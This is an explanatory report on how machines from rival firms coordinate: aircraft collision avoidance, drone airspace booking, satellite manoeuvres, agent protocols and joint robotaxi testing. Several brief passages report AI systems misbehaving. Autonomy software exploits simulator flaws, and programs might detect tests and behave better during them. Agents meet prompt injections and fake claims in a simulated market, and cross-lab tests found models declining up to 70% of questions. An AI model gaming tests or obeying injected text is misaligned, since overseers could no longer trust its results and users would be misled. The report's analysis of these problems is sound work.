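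The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, describes the process in a booklet. According to the FAA, an encounter between two equipped aircraft goes like this:

1. Each unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft. Their transponders, radios that answer such queries, reply in a way that shows how far away they are and usually how high.
2. The unit divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left. Two airliners that are 6.5 nautical miles apart and closing at 0.2 nautical miles a second have about 32 seconds.
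3. When the time gets short, the unit announces "traffic, traffic" so that the pilots look for the other aircraft.
4. If the danger continues, one unit usually declares the other aircraft a threat slightly before the other unit does the same. It chooses up or down from the geometry of the encounter and sends the other unit a restriction. If it has chosen to climb, the restriction leaves the other unit only descents.
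5. The second unit checks for a restriction before it chooses. It then picks the opposite direction, works out for itself how strong the manoeuvre must be, and sends a matching restriction back.
6. Both units repeat their messages once a second for as long as the advice lasts.

Occasionally both units declare a threat at the same moment and choose the same direction. Each transponder has a unique numerical address, and the aircraft with the higher address then reverses its choice. The rule is arbitrary, but it is quick and gives the airlines nothing to dispute. If the aircraft's later movements make the advice wrong, the one with the lower address can reverse the advice to both, but only once.

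The messages that TCAS units exchange contain nothing about an aircraft's route or cargo, or its airline's procedures. But competing manufacturers, such as Bendix-King and Honeywell in the early US trials, build the units to a common standard that covers the logic for choosing the advice to pilots as well as the messages. A robotaxi standard modelled on TCAS would therefore fix part of how every firm's car makes decisions, which is a much bigger demand on developers than a common message format.

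Governments can require competitors to follow a common standard. After an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats to carry TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system.

TCAS II also gives some protection against aircraft that don't have it. If the other aircraft's transponder reports its altitude, TCAS II can still advise a climb or descent, though the two aircraft cannot coordinate. If the transponder doesn't report altitude, the pilots get only a traffic warning, and if the other aircraft has no working transponder, they get no warning. Some earlier designs protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment. TCAS relies on transponders that most aircraft already carried, so the first airline to install it benefited immediately.

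The FAA's safety study estimated that TCAS would reduce near collisions by more than 90%, but found that it would also cause a few new ones. The estimate depends on pilots responding in the way TCAS was designed for, normally within five seconds.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both had TCAS, and the two units had chosen opposite directions. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, gives this sequence:

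| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | Flying level at 36,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | The crew starts to descend, and TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, which the crew begins about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order | Descending |
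| 21:35:10 | Descending | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | Descending | The crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises a faster climb | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, had issued a command to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. He had reason to trust a person who could see both aircraft on radar, and the regulations and instructions about TCAS did not clearly require him to follow it instead. BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, found them incomplete and partly contradictory.

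The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. The main telephone system was off for maintenance, and the visual conflict alert was unavailable. He noticed the danger late, but BFU concluded that his order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Tupolev would have passed below a Boeing that stayed level. The TCAS advice would presumably have worked too if both crews had followed it, but the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

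A convention therefore needs a rule for when another authority gives a conflicting order. The FAA tells pilots to follow TCAS over a controller's instruction. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, gives TCAS advice precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

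Engineers also changed the software. Version 7.1, approved in 2008, detects when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending because one is not following the software's advice. It can then reverse its instructions, so in a similar encounter it could tell the Boeing's crew to climb.

Two machines would probably follow coordinated advice more reliably than two crews. But a robotaxi can also receive orders from people such as police officers or remote operators. If it agreed to wait for another car and its remote operator then told it to go, it would have conflicting instructions, much as the Tupolev's crew did.

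### How rival drone firms book airspace

TCAS resolves conflicts between aircraft in the last minute before a possible collision. Competing drone delivery firms try to prevent conflicts by agreeing before takeoff where each drone will be. Their drones fly beyond their operators' sight at or below 400 feet, where air traffic controllers usually don't keep them apart.

The rules come from F3548, a standard that the American organisation ASTM published in 2021. A service supplier handles each operator's flight plans. Some operators, such as Wing, act as their own supplier, while others hire one. The suppliers find each other through a shared directory, which Rios (2024) describes for NASA in *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes*. The open-source project InterUSS maintains the directory's software.

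A booking works as follows:

1. The supplier describes the flight as blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time.
2. It asks the directory which other suppliers have plans in the area.
3. It gets the details of those plans from the suppliers themselves. If any blocks overlap with its own, it changes the route or the time.
4. It files the new plan with the directory, together with the current version number of every other plan that it had to take into account.
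5. The directory accepts the plan if the numbers are complete and up to date. If a rival has filed or changed a plan in the meantime, it rejects the filing, and the supplier has to check again.

The version numbers prevent double booking. Suppose two suppliers check the same block at the same moment and both find it empty. The first to file gets the block. The second doesn't have the new plan's version number, so the directory rejects its filing. One of InterUSS's automated tests for suppliers checks for this rejection.

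The directory does not store flight details, according to InterUSS's *USS to USS Discovery and Synchronization*, and no firm has to disclose how its drones detect obstacles or plan routes. But a competitor with flights in the same area does receive the blocks of airspace and the times. It could use them to count a rival's deliveries and guess which streets get the most. The firms evidently accept this in order to fly there.

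They also didn't have to trust one company with the directory, because several organisations can run synchronised copies and a supplier gets the same answer from any of them. Rios notes that this removed the need to "pick a winner" as host. *Permissioned Blockchain in Advanced Air Mobility* (2025) suggests running the directory on a blockchain, a record that all the hosts keep jointly. Competitors could then check afterwards who had filed first.

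Airspace is first come, first served, so the order of filing matters. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (2025), a simulation study, notes that this favours operators whose messages reach the directory faster and works poorly when networks are slow or under attack. In the simulation, a drone that strayed from its plan had 60 seconds to complete a new one before its operator had to declare a contingency. In busy airspace, rivals' new filings could repeatedly make the version numbers out of date during those 60 seconds.

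A medical delivery should not have to wait because a food delivery was booked first. According to Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, a draft planning document from the drone firm DroneUp, the US suppliers planned to introduce two priority levels by March 2026. A high-priority flight may overlap with low-priority ones, and operators must justify their use of high priority to a committee.

### Who makes the drone firms comply

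*Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper the US government presented to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes how enforcement works. Suppliers sign a governance agreement and sit on committees that oversee data sharing, with the FAA and NASA as observers. A new supplier has to show in tests that its software works with the other suppliers'. The FAA separately reviews each supplier and issues a letter of acceptance if the service meets the standard.

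Operators can then rely on the service to control the risk of drones hitting each other, which helps them get permission for long-distance flights and gives firms a commercial reason to join. Wing and Zipline received the first letters in July 2024, and 17 suppliers and operators were taking part by January 2026.

Cooperation has been slow at times. In Butterworth-Hayes's *One year on*, industry participants describe having to negotiate how to treat priority flights. New suppliers have 60 days to qualify, plus an automatic 30-day extension, and some have still missed the deadline. Changing the governance rules takes 90 days.

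A supplier's failure can also affect its rivals. Butterworth-Hayes reports rare cases during qualification in which one company's system failure prevented new flights from being authorised elsewhere. This follows from the design, since nobody can check for overlaps with a supplier that doesn't respond. The FAA's *UTM Field Test (UFT) Final Report* (2023) had already listed handling unavailable suppliers as unfinished work, along with monitoring whether drones stay within their plans. The live system has since added that monitoring, according to Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, which summarises a Virginia Tech report.

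### Results from Texas

In June 2024, Wing and Manna operated the first commercial flights to use the system in shared airspace, in North Texas, with ANRA Technologies as a supplier. In May 2025, Wing and another delivery firm, Flytrex, announced through Business Wire that they were using the system in daily operations, the first time two US drone delivery services had done so.

Unmanned Airspace's *Results are in from the first US automated UTM service* (2026) gives Wing and Flytrex's figures for January and February 2026. The two firms made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace around two towns near Dallas. They flew at the same time on 30 of the 31 active days, and one Wing site was 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's delivery area. The firms reported no airspace conflicts.

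This is good evidence that competitors can run such a system every day, but weaker evidence that the system is safe. A "conflict" seems to mean an overlap between plans, and the directory is designed to stop overlapping plans from going through unnoticed. To judge the risk of a collision, engineers would need to know how often drones left their blocks and how often two plans would have overlapped without the system. The published results include neither figure. Even if every flight had been a fair test, zero failures in 8,000 flights would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1 in 2,700.

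ASTM acknowledges that the standard's safety case covers only the planning of flights that don't overlap and is not a full safety case for any operator. Helicopters and hobbyists' drones may not be in the directory, and a gust of wind can push a drone out of its block. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) treats planning as the first of several layers, followed by keeping drones apart in flight and, as a last resort, avoidance equipment on the drone.

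### From emails to shared paths in orbit

Satellite operators usually have hours or days to respond to a possible collision, so they can often use slower messages. In August 2019, tracking data showed that the European Space Agency's (ESA) wind-measuring satellite Aeolus might hit Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's internet satellites. ESA emailed SpaceX. The estimated chance of a collision was then about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX did not plan to move its satellite.

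The estimate later rose above 1 in 1,000, ten times the level at which ESA normally acts. SpaceX said that a bug in its paging system had kept its on-call engineer from seeing the later messages. On 2 September, about half an orbit before the closest approach, ESA fired Aeolus's thrusters to raise its orbit.

ESA's maneuver worked because Starlink 44 stayed on its path. If SpaceX had also decided to move its satellite at the last minute, the two maneuvers could have caused a collision, and there was no rule for which operator should move. NASA and SpaceX agreed on such a rule in March 2021. When a Starlink satellite and a NASA spacecraft might come too close, SpaceX moves its satellite and NASA keeps its spacecraft on course.

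This convention is simple, but it fits poorly with satellites that plan their own manoeuvres. The four small satellites of NASA's Starling mission, launched in July 2023, can plan theirs. After the main mission ended in 2024, NASA began testing with SpaceX how Starling and Starlink could coordinate. The operators share their satellites' planned paths, so that each side's software can account for the other's next move before planning its own. The paths don't reveal what a satellite is for or how its software chose the manoeuvre.

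The tests involve two willing partners, and no international body can order a satellite operator to take part or to move. According to SpaceX, in late 2025 it did not have the planned path of another operator's satellite, which was expected to pass about 9 km from one of its own. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred, which cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. SpaceX says it detected the change and had its own satellite respond within an hour, whereas a robotaxi in a similar situation might have only a second to respond.

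### What cars could tell each other

Engineers have already written standards for messages between vehicles. The US Basic Safety Message, from the engineering association SAE International, contains a vehicle's position, speed, heading, acceleration, braking and size. A car normally sends it ten times a second. Europe's Cooperative Awareness Message is similar. Both use short-lived identifiers so that outsiders cannot easily follow one car for long, and neither includes the owner's name or the car's destination.

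A Basic Safety Message might have prevented the collision between Talos and Skynet, because Talos's software would have received Skynet's speed directly. It would not have prevented the braking crash, because it doesn't include a car's braking limit.

These messages mostly describe what a car is doing now. Another SAE standard, J3186, lets a car propose a manoeuvre and the cars it affects accept or refuse, which is closer to what two cars need at a narrow gap. In the Austin standoff, the Waymo could have asked the Zoox to hold still while it passed. But a car can refuse, so developers would still need a convention for deciding which request takes priority.

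As of late 2026, there is no sign that robotaxis from Waymo, Zoox or Tesla exchange any of these messages with cars from the other two companies. US law does not require them to. NHTSA proposed in 2017 to require vehicle-to-vehicle radios in new cars, but withdrew the proposal in 2023.

Developers of self-driving cars have little reason to be the first to let their cars exchange messages. A car gains nothing by sending a message that no other car receives, and it must be able to drive safely without receiving any, because cyclists, pedestrians and most other cars don't send them. A false message could also make a car brake for a vehicle that isn't there, so a developer would have to check each message against the car's own sensors, which removes some of the benefit.

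TCAS was useful to its first adopters because it relied on equipment that other aircraft already had. The nearest equivalent on the road is a car's lights. Drivers already understand brake lights and indicators, and a camera can read them without any agreement between companies. Some regulators have also let Mercedes-Benz fit turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself. Another car's software can use a light like this to recognise that a stationary vehicle is not simply parked, although the light doesn't show what the vehicle will do next.

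### What Agent2Agent settles

Software agents can exchange much richer messages without new radios. The Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies work together without showing each other their memory, tools or internal reasoning. Google released it in April 2025 and two months later handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

Suppose a customer's travel agent program is booking a hotel. It reads the hotel agent's "card", a file that lists what the agent can do, where to contact it and how to log in. It then sends a request. The hotel's agent can open a task, report that it is working or needs more information, and return the result. Both developers know the format in advance, so neither has to write special software for the other.

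Common standards only partly settle how agents prove their identity. Agents log in with ordinary web security methods, and a company can digitally sign the card describing its agent. The signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card, but not that the company exists or that a customer allowed an agent to spend $400. Google's separate payments protocol, published in September 2025, helps with spending by adding signed records of what a customer has authorised.

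Honesty is harder to standardize, because an agent's card is its company's own description and the Agent2Agent protocol has no way to check it. The protocol would deliver the fake awards and prompt injections from Microsoft's simulated market as reliably as honest descriptions. It also has no rule for who gets the last hotel room when two agents ask at once, so the hotel decides.

The booksellers' programs could have followed such a protocol perfectly and still driven up each other's prices. Any format that doesn't govern how agents behave has the same limit, whereas TCAS and the drone standard also restrict what the machines may do next.

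Agent2Agent is voluntary, and no authority checks an agent's conduct before it joins. If a business doesn't use the protocol, an agent can use the business's website or go elsewhere.

### Militaries that do not trust each other

Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, propose an agreement between countries on incidents involving autonomous military systems. Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of their warships harassing and sometimes colliding with each other. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's ships, signal their manoeuvres and not practise attacks on those ships. The two navies also met every year to discuss incidents.

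The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union needed little trust, because it did not limit weapons or require inspections, and each captain could see whether the other ship was keeping its distance. An agreement for uncrewed ships and aircraft could work the same way, with rules about distance and signals that show what a vehicle is about to do. Each side would keep its software, sensors and missions secret. Both governments would benefit if the agreement prevented an accidental escalation like the one in the RAND wargame.

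Captains could use judgement about what "keeping clear" meant, but a program needs a more exact rule, such as staying 500 metres away. If a rival knows that an uncrewed ship will always turn away at that distance, it can steer the ship by choosing which side to approach from. A taxi company may be similarly tempted to have its cars push past others that always yield, but a navy has fewer reasons to resist that temptation.

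It would also be hard to tell whether a drone had passed too close by accident or on orders. Its government could blame the software, and the other side would need records that the agreement lets everyone keep secret to disprove this. The annual meetings might help if each side brought some of its data on an incident, much as MIT and Cornell did.

An agreement of this kind also does not stop deliberate acts. In February 1988, while the 1972 agreement was in force, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about whether the Americans had the right to be there. Horowitz and Scharre's proposal is therefore most useful for encounters that neither government wants to turn into a fight. It looks most practical at sea, where vehicles are fairly slow and officers may have time to call each other. It would help much less with missiles or software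 attacks.

### The arrangements compared

Firms comply most with shared standards when taking part helps them get permission to operate, as in aviation. Robotaxi firms already need permits in California, so a state could attach a similar condition, such as requiring cars from different firms to use the same rule for which car backs up at a narrow gap.

| Arrangement | Message | What stays private | Who breaks ties | Who enforces it | What happens with a non-participant |
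|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | A restriction to climbing or descending | Route, cargo and airline procedures | The aircraft with the higher address reverses | Aviation regulators | Uncoordinated advice if it reports its altitude, no protection if it has no working transponder |
| Drone flight planning | Blocks of airspace with times | Customer, cargo and the drone's software | Whoever files first, except for priority flights | The suppliers' committees and the FAA | The drone needs other means of avoiding it |
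| NASA and SpaceX satellites | Planned paths | Purpose and software | Under the 2021 agreement, SpaceX moves | The two partners | Operators track it and move out of the way |
| Basic Safety Message | Position, speed, heading and braking | Owner, destination and software | Traffic law, as the message has no rule | Nobody in the US | The car relies on its own sensors |
| Agent2Agent | Abilities, requests and results | Memory, tools and reasoning | The companies involved | Nobody | The agent uses a website or goes elsewhere |
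| Proposed military agreement | Signals and agreed behaviour | Software, sensors and mission | Agreed rules about distance and right of way | The governments, through meetings and the threat of retaliation | Commanders have to guess what it will do |

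## Testing combinations of systems that no single organisation holds

A common standard reduces the ways in which different firms' machines can conflict, but somebody still has to check that the machines work together. New drone service suppliers must pass tests with the other suppliers' software before they join the system. A similar test for driverless cars would take much more work, because the cars meet in more kinds of situation and nobody has all the software.

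### The number of combinations

Suppose that five makers each have four software versions on the road, which makes 20 variants. A pair can consist of two cars with the same version, since identical Waymos have blocked each other too. The number of possible pairs and groups of three is then

$$\binom{21}{2} = 210 \quad \text{and} \quad \binom{22}{3} = 1{,}540$$

| | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
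| All cars from one maker | 50 | 100 |
| Cars from at least two makers | 160 | 1,440 |
| Total | 210 | 1,540 |

Each maker could test its own 10 pairs without help. The 160 mixed pairs all need software from two rivals.

Each car's position also matters, because a car that behaves well on a side road may behave badly on the main road. If a scene has three starting positions, 20 variants can fill them in 8,000 ways. With five road layouts, four kinds of weather and five arrival times, there are 800,000 combinations.

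If each simulation took a minute, 1,000 computers could run all of these in about 13 hours, so the number of software versions alone doesn't make testing impossible. But real traffic varies in many more ways, and adding six details with five options each would increase the time to nearly 24 years.

### Choosing which combinations to test

Testers of ordinary software use pairwise sampling, which means choosing tests so that every pair of settings appears together at least once. One pair might be version 7 on the side road with version 12 on the main road, and another might be version 7 with rain. In the example, 400 well-chosen tests cover every pair, whereas testing every full combination would take 800,000.

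Testing fewer combinations is worthwhile if most failures depend on only one or two settings. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2004 that most failures did in four kinds of conventional software.

It may be less true of cars. If a failure needs particular versions in all three positions, the 400 tests have a 5% chance of including that combination. If it needs two particular versions and a particular one of the five road layouts, the chance is 20%. The collision between Talos and Skynet needed at least a false obstacle, a tight corner and a bug that made a lane too wide, so a pairwise sample would very probably have missed it.

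Engineers can also look for dangerous combinations by analysis. SafeSoS, the method behind the quarry study that the University of York published, applies to a "system of systems", a group of separate systems that engineers analyse as a whole. It has four stages:

1. At the macro level, analysts and the people who will use the site set its boundary, list typical scenarios and rank the possible losses. They then work out how each loss could come about.
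2. At the meso level, system designers and safety engineers describe how the systems connect and interact.
3. At the micro level, each system's developers describe its parts and behaviour.
4. The analysts apply the guide words from the quarry's hazard study to these descriptions.

At the quarry, a worker with a handheld remote control can take over one driverless carrier at a time, for example to remove it for repair. The analysts could ask what happens if the fleet control system is notified late and sends another carrier along the same route.

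A city could carry out the macro stage for competing robotaxis, and shared standards would supply some of the meso stage. The micro stage requires information that the firms keep secret. Each firm could carry out that stage privately and report only what others need, such as the longest delay before its car responds. This would produce a list of combinations to test first, though the list would be limited by what the analysts had thought of.

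### A central simulator

Alexander and colleagues suggested a central authority that would hold all 20 variants in one detailed simulation. They named several difficulties but did not say how serious each one was.

The simulation must first be accurate enough. The Safety Critical Systems Club notes many cases of autonomy software exploiting flaws in simulators, so a car could pass a test by doing something that would fail on a real road. The simulator must also reproduce how other firms' cars appear to each firm's sensors. Small sensor errors set Skynet moving, and a simulator that gave every car perfect information would have left them out. The authority could check its simulator against recordings of real encounters between different firms' cars, but the firms hold those recordings.

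Choosing the number of runs is also hard. To be 95% confident that two versions collide in fewer than one in $n$ encounters, a tester needs about $3n$ random encounters without a collision. Suppose cars with these versions meet 10,000 times a day. Testing this one pair would take about 110 million runs without a collision to show that they would collide less than once in ten years.

No authority is likely to do that for 210 pairs. It would do better to search deliberately for problems, as STCLocker does for deadlocks, but such a search doesn't measure how often those problems would occur on the road. The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests situation coverage, which measures how many of the relevant kinds of situation the tests have included, though somebody still has to list those situations.

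Updates make test results outdated. When one maker replaces a version, the authority has 20 new pairs and 210 new groups of three to test. If all five makers update monthly, the authority has 100 new pairs to test each month. Requiring makers to wait for the results before releasing an update would leave known faults on the road.

A compromise would be to let a maker install the update in a few cars while the authority tests it. The Safety Critical Systems Club describes a similar practice in data centres, whose operators try a change in a few places before extending it. But gradual releases keep more versions in use at once, which increases the number of pairs to test.

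The last difficulty is deciding which firm has to change when the simulation finds a conflict. Suppose one firm's cars speed up to merge ahead of slower traffic, another firm's cars close the gap, and the two collide. Either firm could fix this. If the newcomer always has to change, the first firm's driving behaviour becomes a standard that nobody else agreed to, but if the established firm has to change, it may need to update thousands of cars each time a competitor arrives. First come, first served is much fairer for the drone firms than it would be here, because a booking lasts minutes and a car's driving behaviour could last years.

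Published reference cars would help with both the updates and the disputes. With five of them, the 20 variants would need 100 tests instead of 210, and a new version would need five instead of 20. A car that failed would have to change, no matter when its maker entered the market. The reference cars would need careful design, because Li and colleagues' proof means that cars could pass tests against poorly chosen ones and still be unsafe together.

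### What the later guidance asks of developers

The working group gave developers a more modest task in its 2022 guidance. Objective PLT2-2, "Interactions preserve platform safety", covers interactions between a platform (a complete product, such as a car) and other systems that are working as designed. A separate objective, PLT2-3, covers systems that are unavailable or unreliable. The booksellers' programs would come under PLT2-2 because neither was broken.

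The Safety Critical Systems Club suggests that a developer test its own fleet by collecting information from cars in service, reproducing their behaviour in a simulator and comparing versions in a standard set of scenarios. The developer must justify how many cars it puts in a test and where they start. It can also give different versions the same inputs and measure how often their outputs differ.

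For cars from competing manufacturers, the guidance returns to the idea of a central authority. Manufacturers would give the authority details of how their systems behave, and it would investigate combinations of those systems, perhaps in simulation. But the guidance acknowledges that regulators may be unwilling or unable to do this.

The fallback is to treat other makers' systems as "essentially unpredictable". If the cars exchange messages, this includes checking that a car copes with bad information. A developer can start at once, and a rival's update doesn't automatically invalidate the results. But a car may pass only because it leaves huge gaps between itself and other vehicles.

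Another weakness of the fallback is that a simulated vehicle can be unpredictable without responding to the car under test. If it brakes and swerves at random, it seldom reacts the same way twice, so it is unlikely to reveal a feedback loop. It could also miss a collision like the one Cavaleri and colleagues simulated.

A developer could build better stand-ins for rivals' cars from the recordings its own cars make on the road. Waymo's cars, for example, presumably record every Zoox they pass. A model fitted to those recordings would respond to the car under test, but it would reproduce the Zoox's behaviour from before its latest update, and only in situations that Waymo had recorded.

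Version 4 of the guidance came out in February 2024. The Safety Critical Systems Club's summary of it describes the same aim and scope as version 3 and mentions no change to this objective. The club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), a companion document from the same month, still follows version 3, as did the club's web page for the working group in May 2026. So there is no sign that version 4 offers a new solution for systems built by competing developers.

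### Testing without showing the software

Firms may be able to test their systems together without disclosing how they work. One way is to run sealed programs in a shared simulator:

1. Each developer gives a neutral host a compiled program, which runs but is hard to read.
2. The host connects the programs to the simulator, which tells each car what its sensors would detect.
3. The programs drive in the same scene while the host records the cars' movements.
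4. After a failure, each developer gets those movements and its own program's internal log, so that it can look for the cause.

Car suppliers already give carmakers working simulations of parts without sharing the source code, using an open standard called the Functional Mock-up Interface.

Even if a driving program is sealed so that nobody can read its code, a rival that could run it a million times would learn when the car yields, which is the information Waymo went to court to protect. The organisation hosting the tests should therefore choose the scenes itself and show each developer only the failures that involve its own cars.

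The host also has to decide what input to give the programs. A list of nearby objects with their speeds is simplest, but it skips the steps in which Talos mistook a slow vehicle for a static one. Realistic laser and camera data would test those steps, but the host would have to build a separate simulation of every firm's sensors.

Finally, a program might behave better in a test than on the road. Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The host can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the sealed program is the same as the one in the cars, but the program might still be able to detect the simulator. To rule that out, the host would need to compare the simulated driving with recordings from the road.

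Supervised track tests avoid the last two problems, because the firms bring real cars and keep their software. The DARPA race was in effect a joint test of this kind. But track tests are slow. Testing 160 mixed pairs in 20 scenes, at five minutes a scene, would take 33 eight-hour days with no repeats. The track is better used for the few scenes that looked worst in simulation.

Some track tests, such as the cruise-control tests, don't need the firms' consent because the cars are on the market. But nobody outside a robotaxi firm can buy its cars to test.

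The third possibility is for rivals to give each other access. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public AI models, with some safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 kept to their instructions and whether they made up facts, among other things. Anthropic tested whether four OpenAI models would flatter users or help with misuse.

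The exchange produced useful comparisons. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more errors. But each company evaluated the other's models one at a time. Anthropic's automated tester was built on Claude, so a Claude model did converse with OpenAI's models, but only as an examiner. Neither company studied what happens when agents from both firms negotiate, share a task or compete.

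This kind of access depends on goodwill. That same summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep allowing safety tests.

Testing interactions should be easier for language models than for cars. Anyone who pays for access to competing companies' models can test them together in a simulated market like Microsoft's, if the terms of service allow it. The results may not apply to a real shop's agent, which also has private instructions and tools.

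### What approval rules require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they are meant to set common safety requirements and a shared validation method. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a parallel technical regulation for countries with other systems, such as the United States.

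Regulation 185 was not yet in force in late 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

According to the negotiators' reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests. The parallel regulation also requires testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

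None of these accounts mentions a test against another maker's automated car. A manufacturer can probably get approval without that test, although an authority could ask how its safety case deals with such cars.

The draft technical regulation says that a system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no numerical performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The collision rule is hard to apply to the earlier braking crash, because each developer could blame the other.

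In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, so regulators usually have no approval stage at which to demand a joint test. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans to take comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters for the guidance, including one on emergency crews and one on advanced testing methods. None is specifically about other firms' automated vehicles, and voluntary guidance wouldn't compel a firm to test with them. NHTSA could try to make joint tests a condition of an exemption like Zoox's.

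Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't itself require tests against other makers' systems, but it leaves much of the detail to later regulations, which could require such tests. It also provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents and demand information. After a crash between two firms' cars, an inspector could obtain both firms' records without relying on the firms to exchange them.

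GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists connectivity and signals to people outside the vehicle among the topics that the UN negotiators left for later when they wrote the first texts. In October 2026, Japan proposed technical requirements for lamps that show when a car is driving itself, as Mercedes-Benz's turquoise ones do. The lamps would be compulsory at the front and rear.

The European Commission has been studying warning signs that regulators could monitor once cars are in service. It tested several measures on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the best measure was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which ranked a crash as riskier than normal driving about 88% of the time. If firms' reports also named the make of the other vehicle, regulators could look for pairs of makes that come too close unusually often. They would find the bad combinations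 on public roads, but would not need to hold anyone's software.
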